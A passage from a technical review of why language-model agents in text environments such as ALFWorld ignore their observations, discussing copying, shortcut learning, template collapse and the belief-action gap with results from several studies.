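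| Description, with ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused by far the most repetition. The deletion restores the input that led to the failed command, and a model with greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same input. The model issues the command again, the harness deletes it again, and the loop continues until the agent runs out of steps. An agent that samples its output at random would sometimes escape the loop, but it would still be sampling from the same probabilities that favoured the mistake.

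None of the remedies that act on the wording helped the agent solve more tasks. In one run with the ban, the model kept the rejected command but attached fragments of the error message to it as an extra argument, which satisfied the ban without fixing the error. The instruction did raise success by 17 points, although it had no clear effect on repetition. With only 24 tasks and one very small model, it's hard to conclude much from differences in success. Besides repeating itself, the agent wrote prose where a command was required in 18% of its actions.

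The table also shows that keeping the failed command and its error in the input reduced repetition by more than half. With the standard record, 31% of failed commands were repeats, compared with 80% when the failed attempt was deleted. The 80% figure is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run cannot be a repeat. The reduction is evidence against a strong reading of the corrective gain, since a negative gain means that the record makes repetition more likely.

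The likely reason is the choice of commands. In the probability measurements, Gumaan supplied the mistakes, and none was a command the model would have produced on its own. Adding such a command to the input made an improbable string a plausible output. In the free runs, the failed command was already the model's first choice, so copying could not raise its rank, and the error message could only help or do nothing. It's also possible that any change to the input would have disturbed the output enough to avoid some repeats. The corrective gain therefore measures how strongly a model tends to copy text in its input, not whether an agent would do better without a record of its own mistakes. Measuring the gain on commands the models chose themselves would address this, but Gumaan avoided doing so because each model would then have a different set of mistakes.

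### Does copying fade in larger models?

Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell with model size, from 21.7 nats at 135 million parameters to 16.1 at 360 million and 11.7 at 1.7 billion. The meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 nats, so although the larger models copied less, they did not respond better to the error.

A straight line fitted to the gains of all six models against the logarithm of their size reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this figure. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to between 20 and 79 billion, and the largest model he tested is less than a tenth the size of the lowest estimate. The gain might turn positive at a smaller size if large models begin to use the error message, or never if copying stops shrinking.

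Results from other studies differ on the trend. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their history already contains their own mistakes, and that this also happens in larger models without a thinking mode. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning before each action may therefore do more to reduce the effect than increasing model size.

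However, reasoning does not always remove the influence of earlier attempts. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem. On 13 hard problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 52% to 19% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 87.5% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 94% to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the 2024 problems, the two proprietary models lost less than one percentage point. Open-weight models still did worse on most tasks even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, their solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions they produced without one. The drafts came from a fixed set of models, so a text can influence a model that did not write it.

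*Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the conversation, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a planted answer. Some of these matches would happen by chance, since such questions have few wrong options. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that a model's final answer usually stays close to its preceding reply, and equally close whether that reply was good or bad.

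The most relevant test for newer models is *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 among its five models. In each conversation, the user revealed a task piece by piece. The researchers replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the full task at once. At least one replacement helped in 64% of these conversations, but most individual replacements changed nothing. With about six attempts per conversation, some improvements would occur by luck, although a control with Qwen3-14B found a benefit beyond that of running the model again.

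Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, likewise found that shortening a model's past replies to one sentence each often left the quality of its answers unchanged. A few of a model's earlier replies can thus mislead it badly while the rest make little difference. These results come from conversations, however, where the "observations" are messages from a user. They could be quite different in a text world that returns "Nothing happens." twenty times in a row.

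### Failed turns in ALFWorld

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the effect of failed commands in ALFWorld itself. (They are a different group from Wang, Leong and colleagues, who proposed belief inertia.) In ordinary games, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed commands, and 6.7% of the time when failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Other models show similar gaps:

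| Model | Success without errors | Success with errors | Games with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.5% | 33.3% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.1% | 27.8% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.2% | 42.9% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.5% | 20.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.1% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

We can't infer the effect of the failed text from these gaps, since a hard game causes both errors and defeat. To isolate that effect, Wang, An and colleagues paused games a quarter or half of the way through and inserted up to three failed turns, each an invalid command with its error message. They kept the state of the house and the number of remaining steps the same. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

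| Turns inserted | Point in the game | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | One quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | One quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The content of the failed turns thus caused a loss of 1.9 to 3.8 points beyond the loss from the added text. Two repeats of the quarter-way experiment gave nearly the same figures. The effect is real but modest. With three inserted turns, neutral text alone produced about two thirds of the loss. Even the whole loss is small next to Qwen3-8B's 32-point gap between games with and without errors. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the games or the steps that failed commands use up.

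This experiment only partly supports the copying account. It inserted the command and the error message together, so it can't separate copying from meaning as Gumaan did. An agent might also do worse because the failed turns make its history look like an incompetent player's, and it continues in that style without repeating any particular command. The experiment measured success in the whole game, so we don't know how often the agent ignored an observation along the way.

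Deleting failed turns helped here, unlike in Gumaan's runs. Removing the most recent one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the two most recent raised it by 13.6 to 20.0, though on a different set of games. The results probably differ from Gumaan's because his harness deleted every failure as soon as it happened, so the agent could repeat the same command forever. Wang, An and colleagues deleted turns only once, when they paused the game. If the agent then repeated the mistake, the new failure stayed in its input. Other turns may also have followed the deleted ones, in which case the agent's input was not exactly the one that had caused the mistake.

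Their own remedy is to train agents to produce fewer failures. The agent earns one reward for success and another for the share of its commands that the environment could execute. The training method scores each reward against other attempts at the same task before combining them, so that neither dominates. In ALFWorld, this raised Qwen3-8B's success from 31.2% with ordinary RL to 41.2%, and reduced the share of failed text in its history from 8.7% to 2.8%. Success in games that contained at least one error also rose, from 21.0% to 52.4%. That could mean the agent learned to recover from errors, or only that it made fewer of them per game. A reward for valid commands does not in itself require an agent to read its observations more carefully.

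### Repeating a command and moving on

Copying explains some cases of neglect better than others. It fits the *STAPO* agent that repeated "look at cd 2" right after the command failed, and Yao and colleagues' agent that kept writing the same sentence about needing a clean knife. It can also explain good behaviour, as when Xu and colleagues' agents copied a check from an invented history.

But the copying explanation fits badly with Chen and Chen's slip test, where GiGPO-7B nearly always moved on after a silent failure instead of repeating the command. An agent that mainly copied its last command should have repeated it far more often. Copying could still play a part if the agent was continuing a familiar sequence of steps, but that sequence would come from its training rather than the text in its input.

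### Where search agents direct their attention

Attention weights seem to offer a more direct way to compare an agent's own words with the environment's. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured them in agents that answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. Observations, such as search results and opened pages, made up over 85% of the text by the end of a run. Yet when the agent began a new piece of reasoning, 53.7% of its attention went to its own earlier reasoning and only 25.6% to observations, so reasoning received roughly ten times as much attention per token.

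This looks like strong support for the copying account, but a large attention weight does not prove a large influence. An attention head produces a weighted sum,

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the information that the head takes from it. A token with a high weight can contribute little if its $v_j$ is small or if later parts of the network ignore it. Averages over many heads also hide cases in which a single head picks out the one fact that matters.

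An agent can also use an observation indirectly, through its own notes. If it read a page five turns ago and wrote down the relevant date, it uses the page when it attends to that note. An agent that takes good notes would therefore show this pattern of high attention to reasoning and low attention to observations, even if it neglected nothing.

The measurement also has narrower limits. Zhang and colleagues recorded attention only at the first token of each reasoning step, before the agent had written anything that might direct it to a particular fact. They used three Qwen models in which only one layer in four has standard attention, so they did not measure the other layers.

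The newest observation received about 10% of the attention, roughly as much as the newest reasoning. This peak makes sense because the agent has not yet summarised that observation in its own words and can only use it by reading it directly. The share fell to 1.7% for observations slightly further back and to about 0.7% for most of the rest, whereas attention to reasoning rose again to about 4% for the oldest turns, where the agent had written its initial plan. The low total for observations therefore mostly reflects old ones. These agents do attend to the latest observation, which is the one that matters for neglect, though the attention weights can't show whether they use it correctly.

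In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested influence more directly by replacing all but the five most recent observations with placeholders. For Qwen3.5-35B with the best search tool, this masking raised accuracy from 62.9% to 74.6%, but it also produced about one new wrong answer for every three it corrected. Some answers would have changed anyway because the agents sampled their output at random, but the new errors suggest that agents sometimes need even observations that receive very little attention.

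This masking normally left error messages visible. When the researchers hid old error messages too, but left the faulty calls visible, the failure rate for attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 20.4% to 24.6% for one with 9 billion. The test covered only 100 questions, but it suggests that these models used the information that a call had failed, even when the failure was more than five turns old.

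## Third explanation: training lets agents succeed without reading observations

When GiGPO-7B fails to pick up a bowl and walks to the sink anyway, it is repeating what worked in training, where picking up a bowl always succeeded. According to the shortcut explanation, agents neglect observations because they learn habits like this one. If a model can predict the expert's action, or choose one that earns reward, from its past commands or a fixed routine, training does little to make it use the observation.

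### Copycat policies

Researchers who trained cars and robots by imitation ran into this problem before language model agents existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were hidden during training, the network would have to learn to brake when it sees the pedestrian.

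de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks. In the Atari game Pong, the extra information reduced the network's error on expert recordings it had not trained on, but also reduced its score when it played. The usual check for overfitting, which is to test on fresh recordings, therefore can't detect the problem.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form, in which the network repeats the expert's previous action. Their example is a car at a traffic light. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for the first 40, while the light is red, and accelerates for the other 60. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 98 of the last 99 actions correctly. Its only mistake is at the frame where the light turns green.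 When this policy drives the car, it starts by braking, and the car never moves because the policy ignores the light and keeps repeating its own previous action.

According to Wen and colleagues, copycat policies arise when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can recover past actions from its input. They trained networks on expert recordings of six simulated robots, then measured how well a separate predictor could guess each action from the previous nine actions alone. The networks' actions were more predictable than the expert's for all six robots. For a one-legged hopping robot, the predictor's error was about eight times lower on the network's actions than on the expert's. Networks tended to earn less reward when their actions were more predictable relative to the expert's.

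More recordings do not always help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller for which copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. A general remedy is to let the learner act and have an expert label the situations it encounters, but this is expensive.

### Which observations training makes worth reading

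Language model agents meet the second condition automatically, because the harness writes their past commands into the input. Whether they meet the first depends on the step. Let $c$ be the input without the latest observation $o$, and let $a$ be the expert's next action. In SFT, the most that a model can gain by reading $o$ is the reduction in its average loss,

$$I(a; o \mid c) = H(a \mid c) - H(a \mid c, o),$$

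where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the expert's action. If this quantity is zero, a model that ignores the observation can fit the training data as well as one that reads it.

After a successful "take bowl 1", an expert with a bowl to clean always goes to the sink. Both terms are zero, so SFT gives the model no reason to read the confirmation. A search is different. Suppose the expert finds the target at one in five of the receptacles it visits. A model that doesn't read the list of objects can do no better than give "take" a probability of 0.2 each time, for an average loss of

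$$-0.2 \ln 0.2 - 0.8 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that reads the list can reduce this almost to zero, a large gain by the standards of fine-tuning.

The shortcut account therefore predicts that trained agents will neglect reports of success and failure much more than lists of objects. The same argument applies to RL. The prediction matches Chen and Chen's finding that GiGPO-7B responds to edited observations on average but hardly at all to a false report of failure.

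This account explains the knife on the table less well. Training does give the model a reason to read that list, or at least the admissible-action list, and an agent that relied on the latter would still have taken the knife. The best defence of the account is that an agent in a failing game is no longer in the kind of situation it trained on. Expert runs in Wang, Leong and colleagues' data last about eight turns, so they contain few examples of finding a knife after thirty steps of searching. By then, moving on to the next receptacle has been right many times in a row, like braking at the red light.

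### Reasoning that stops varying with the input

RL could also make an agent's written reasoning less dependent on what it reads. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They split the total variety of a model's reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same, and $I(X; Z)$ measures how much it depends on the input. Developers often monitor only $H(Z \mid X)$. A model that has twenty ways of writing "I should plan my route carefully" and uses them for every puzzle scores well on that measure, although its reasoning does not depend on the puzzle.

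To estimate input dependence, Wang, Gui and colleagues take a batch of inputs and the model's reasoning for each. They calculate how probable each piece of reasoning is given every input in the batch, then count how often the true input gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, this would happen only 1.6% of the time if the reasoning ignored its input.

They trained mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, mathematics and web shopping. Without countermeasures, input dependence fell early in training, before the success rate did, while the variation for a fixed input stayed high. Across training runs, their best estimate of input dependence correlated positively with success (0.39), while the measures of variation had a slightly negative correlation with it.

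Their explanation starts from how RL compares attempts. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. More precisely, the part of the update that comes from the task is bounded by the spread of the rewards:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid X = x)}.$$

The objective also contains terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its output varied, and their strength depends little on the rewards. When rewards barely differ, these terms dominate the update and, according to this explanation, gradually reduce the differences between the model's responses to different inputs.

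To test this, Wang, Gui and colleagues ranked the Sokoban puzzles at each training step by how much their rewards varied, then trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking.

| Puzzles used for training | Success | Estimated input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

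Reward variance clearly matters, although success does not fall steadily from quarter to quarter, contrary to what the researchers say. It is less certain that input dependence is the reason. In another experiment, training on only the high-variance puzzles raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and more than doubled input dependence. But an agent can evidently improve while its reasoning becomes less specific to its input. When the researchers kept every puzzle and trained on only the best and worst eight attempts at each, success rose to 16.8% while input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

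The role of the other terms is also uncertain. One of them keeps the model close to its starting point by comparing its outputs with the starting model's for the same input. If the starting model's reasoning depended on its input, this term should help to preserve that dependence. Wang, Gui and colleagues show that the combined pull of these terms is equally strong for all puzzles, but this doesn't establish that it pushes the reasoning towards a template.

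The main limitation for studying observational neglect is that $X$ is the whole input, so an agent could score well just by restating its task and its last few moves. A more relevant measure would vary only the latest observation, as Chen and Chen did for actions.

### Trained agents attend more to observations and less to the task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found that during training, agents' attention to the current observation rose overall and their attention to the task description fell. This is nearly the opposite of the simplest version of the shortcut account, in which training teaches agents to stop looking at their observations. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on recorded runs from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. At intervals during training, they fed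 each model the same 500 recorded inputs and responses per environment and measured the attention from the response to each part of the input. They also trained Qwen3-4B with RL, and again attention to the observation rose and attention to the task description fell in all three environments.

Since attention weights don't establish what influences a model's actions, Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested behaviour. They took recorded situations, replaced each task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the recorded agent was about to select a blue product, the new task asked for a red one. They then measured how often the model still chose the recorded action. The table gives this percentage before and after training.

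| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 1.4 → 12.6 | 0.5 → 2.6 | 10.0 → 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

Part of the rise probably comes from greater skill. An untrained model rarely chooses the expert's action even when given the right task, so it also rarely chooses it when given the wrong one. But a model that had learned to follow its task would have stopped choosing that action when the task changed, and Ministral-8B still chose it more than half the time in ALFWorld.

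Frontier models can also act without a usable task description. Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced the description with "xxxx" in 400 situations from the three environments and told five models that they could ask the user a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, such as when the agent had carried a phone to a closed safe, but only 28.9% of the time when the next step was unclear.

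This result is less serious than it looks. The history was still in the input, and an agent that has brought a phone to a safe can make a good guess about its task. Opening the safe also does no harm if the guess is wrong. In a follow-up with complete games, Liu, Lin and colleagues shortened the ALFWorld tasks to keywords, such as "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question and still won 90% of the games, compared with 94.7% with the full task. Not asking did more harm in ScienceWorld, where the edited tasks left out essential information, such as which box an answer belonged in, and success fell from 84% to 52%. The model asked no questions in 59 of the 62 games that it won with the full task but lost with the edited one.

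These findings count against the claim that training makes agents ignore observations, but they fit a more general version of the shortcut account. Fine-tuning makes a model rely more on whatever best predicts the recorded action. In these environments, that is often the observation together with the recent history, because someone holding a clean plate next to a cabinet usually puts the plate in it. The task description adds little at most steps, so the model learns to rely on it less. Fine-tuning would make an agent neglect observations in the same way only when they are redundant, such as a confirmation that always arrives.

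The attention results are compatible with this because they average over all the recorded steps. Attention to observations could rise during searches and stay low after a failed command. Neglect of the task also can't explain the knife example, since the agent writes down what it is looking for.

Liu, Lin and colleagues propose a remedy that could apply to observations too. During SFT, they calculate the model's loss on the recorded response twice, once with the true task and once with a similar but different task. They add a penalty if

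$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{true}}}$$

falls below its value at the start of training, which would mean that the response had come to depend less on the task. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often. The replacement has to be similar to the original. With random replacements, success in ScienceWorld was 24.7%, no better than the 25.4% from ordinary SFT, while similar ones gave 32.3%.

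One could make the same comparison with observations by keeping the task and history fixed, removing the knife from the list of objects, and penalising the model if "take knife 1" remained almost as likely. If the shortcut explanation is right, this would train the dependence on observations that the model lacks.

### Training agents to predict observations

A different remedy uses the observations as training targets. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RL for agents applies its loss only to the tokens the agent wrote. The observations are in the input and affect later actions, but the model isn't trained to predict them. SFT on recorded responses likewise trains the model only on the expert's output.

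Excluding observations from the loss does not by itself cause neglect. The model isn't trained to predict observations, but it can still learn to use them. If reading the list of objects helps it choose the right command, the loss on that command will strengthen the connections that carry information from the list.

Adding a loss for prediction gives the combined objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} = -\frac{1}{|o_{t+1}|} \sum_i \log p\big(o_{t+1}^{(i)} \mid h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}^{(<i)}\big).$$

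The first term trains the agent's actions as before. The second trains the same model to predict each token of the next observation, given the action $a_t$ and the history $h_t$ up to the current observation. The data come from games the agent has already played, so this requires no further interaction.

The extra term could counter the shortcut because the result of an action often depends on what the agent has just read. To predict the reply to "take knife 1 from table 1", the model has to know whether the knife is on the table. But in ALFWorld, the term gives the model little reason to use observations when the agent chooses from a list of valid commands. Valid commands always work, so the model can predict "You pick up the knife 1 from the table 1" from the command alone. Earlier observations don't help it predict the contents of an unvisited drawer either. Training on data in which every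 command succeeds could even strengthen the agent's expectation of success, which would make neglect worse if belief inertia causes it.

Three methods published in 2026 use this idea. ECHO, which Shrivastava and colleagues developed and applied to command-line work, adds the prediction loss to every update with a fixed weight of 0.05. PaW, introduced in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also combines the two losses in each update, but it reduces the weight of prediction as the agent's reward rises and applies the prediction loss only to the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain of its action. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate prediction update after every few RL updates, and an interval of four worked best.

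The table gives success rates, in percent, when each method is added to GRPO. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a newer version of the command-line benchmark that Engländer and colleagues used.

| Method | Benchmark | Model | GRPO alone | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3-8B | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| | | Qwen3-8B, after SFT | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| | | Qwen3-14B | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| PaW | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.0 | 77.9 |
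| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| TAPO | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 83.6 |
| | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 66.2 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 73.7 |

Prediction improved results in every comparison, but some of the gains are small. ECHO roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's successes, but only from 12 to 23 in 445 attempts, and the model that had already learned from expert runs gained one success. When PaW and TAPO start from the stronger GiGPO algorithm, they add only 1.0 to 2.8 points in ALFWorld, about as much as the results vary between training runs. TAPO also slightly lowered scores on a test of school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% before training, 57.9% after GRPO and 56.5% after TAPO.

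The methods differ in how they treat unpredictable text, such as the product codes in WebShop. An ordinary prediction loss, $-\log p$, pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability $p$. The strength of the push is $1 - p$, or 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. Lu and colleagues instead use a loss of $1 - p$, which makes the strength $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 for the same token. They also stop training on tokens whose probability exceeds 0.2. With the ordinary loss, PaW's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 68.5%, below that of GRPO alone.

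ECHO and TAPO use the ordinary loss and still improve on GRPO, perhaps because they give prediction less influence than PaW does. PaW's weight on prediction is close to 1 when the agent rarely succeeds. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 stalled or harmed the agent, and that at 0.2 some runs degenerated into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

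### Does prediction make agents use what they read?

In the most informative control, Lu and colleagues shuffled the training data so that the model learned to predict observations that had followed other actions. With Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld, the success rate was 72.2%, compared with 77.9% for the correct pairs and 70.0% for GRPO alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning what actions do rather than from extra practice at producing the game's language.

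However, an agent that learns what its actions do may not get better at noticing what happened. If it has learned that a cabinet must be open before it can hold a plate, it will play better even if it reads its observations no more carefully. PaW's largest gain also suggests a more general benefit. Llama-3.2-3B's success rate in WebShop rose from 4.0% with GRPO alone to 62.2% with prediction. With GRPO alone, the model succeeded so rarely that it received hardly any reward to learn from. The prediction loss gave it something else to learn from, which would help whether or not it had been neglecting observations.

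Shrivastava and colleagues directly measured how well models predict terminal output, using runs by a different, stronger model. ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's average loss per token of terminal output from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in its training, while GRPO alone barely changed it. But GRPO raised the model's success on the same tasks from 34% to 55%, so an agent can become much more successful with almost no improvement in predicting its observations.

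ECHO agents built on the two 8-billion-parameter models also ran out of time about half as often, which may mean they got stuck less after errors. But Qwen3-14B, which gained the most on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ran out of time slightly more often with ECHO than without it.

Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward and continued training an ECHO agent on prediction alone. At the best point, success had risen by 3.8 points on familiar kinds of task and by 10 points on a set of Python tasks, where error messages often indicate what to change. On a harder mixed set, it fell by 3.9 points. For the less familiar tasks, they trained only on runs in which every command was well formed, because the model otherwise learned to predict its own failures. The gains show that learning to predict observations can change which commands an agent chooses, but not whether it chose better because it read the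 error messages or because it made fewer errors in the first place.

Li, Peng and colleagues measured how well the TAPO agent predicts the next page in WebShop. They also present one transcript, in which the agent plans to click on an option to see whether the size is 8 and says in advance what it will do in either case. This is the desired behaviour, but one transcript can't show how common it is, or whether the GRPO agent does the same.

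None of the three studies changed an observation and checked whether the next action changed with it. Their ALFWorld results can't replace that test, because PaW and TAPO agents also receive the admissible-action list, and GiGPO-7B won most of its games even when every observation was emptied. Chen and Chen's edits would be easy to apply to PaW and TAPO, which use Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes and the same training algorithms. If prediction reduces neglect, GiGPO-7B's responsiveness to a reported failure should rise well above 0.03 when PaW or TAPO is added.

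## Fourth explanation: the agent knows the state but does not act on it

Belief inertia doesn't easily explain why some agents acknowledge contrary evidence and carry on as before. According to the fourth explanation, an agent can have correct information about its situation without acting on it. If asked, such an agent would correctly say that there is a knife on the table, but it would still go and search a drawer for one.

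Researchers often call this the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it by having Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, press buttons with unknown average payouts. The prompt told the model to follow a standard rule. The rule takes each button's average payout so far, adds a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses, and selects the highest total. The model's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, however, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64%.)

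The model wrote the correct answer just before it chose, so the information was almost certainly available. But the failure may be specific to untried options, because the model did almost as well as the rule when Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start.

### The belief-action gap in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a world where they knew the best move at every step. The world was a 9-by-9 text grid with walls, a key, and a locked door with a goal behind it. At each step, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the whole grid and was told whether it held the key, but got no record of earlier steps. It reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. The data cover 3,194 decisions across 200 episodes. For comparison, the researchers also forced the model to choose a move at each step before reasoning.

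To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained classifiers to predict from its activations where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the classifiers give a probability $b(s)$ for each of the 142 possible states. They also inferred how much the model values each state, $g(s)$, by finding values under which its moves usually lead to the most valuable neighbouring state. These values are meant to capture what the model prefers, which may differ from what the task requires.

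Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The belief-action gap is the value lost because the chosen action isn't the best one given the belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

Even the best action under an uncertain belief can be wrong for the true state. The value of knowing the state is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning the state before it chose:

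$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\Big[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\Big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big].$$

The sum $R + I$ is the expected regret, which compares the chosen action with the best action in each possible state.

Here is an invented example with two states and two moves. The agent is fairly sure that there is a wall to its right.

| State | Probability | Value after moving up | Value after moving right |
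|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the right | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| No wall on the right | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |

Moving up has an expected value of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 4.4$, and moving right has $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2.0$. An agent that knew the state would always pick the better move and get $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 6 = 5.2$ on average. If the agent moves right, then $R = 4.4 - 2.0 = 2.4$ and $I = 5.2 - 4.4 = 0.8$. The expected regret is 3.2, and three quarters of it comes from not acting on the belief.

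Over all 3,194 decisions, the averages were:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, $R + I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43% although the decoded belief became less precise. In states the classifiers had not trained on, the location classifier identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

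But the less precise belief may itself have reduced the gap. Suppose the agent in the example still moves right and its values stay the same, but the decoded probability of a wall drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Moving up is now worth 3.8 and moving right 3.0, so $R$ falls from 2.4 to 0.8 and $I$ rises from 0.8 to 1.6. $R$ also fell and $I$ also rose in the real data, and we can't tell how much of the fall in $R$ came from the less precise belief. The lower precision also doesn't mean that the model had less information after reasoning. The grid is still in its input, so the tokens just before the move don't need to encode the agent's position.

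The inferred values add another uncertainty. On held-out states, they predicted the model's move 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Any move the values don't predict can look like a failure to act on a belief, so part of the gap may have closed because the values fit the later moves better. Scoring both moves with the same belief and the same values would be a fairer comparison.

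The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every classifier was right both before and after reasoning. This may not show that the model had correct knowledge it did not use, because the classifiers could have memorised most of the states involved. Only 762 decisions involved states that were new to the classifiers, and the location classifier was right in about 100 of these after reasoning, so at least 96% of the 2,465 decisions involved states from the classifiers' training data.

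### Settling on a move

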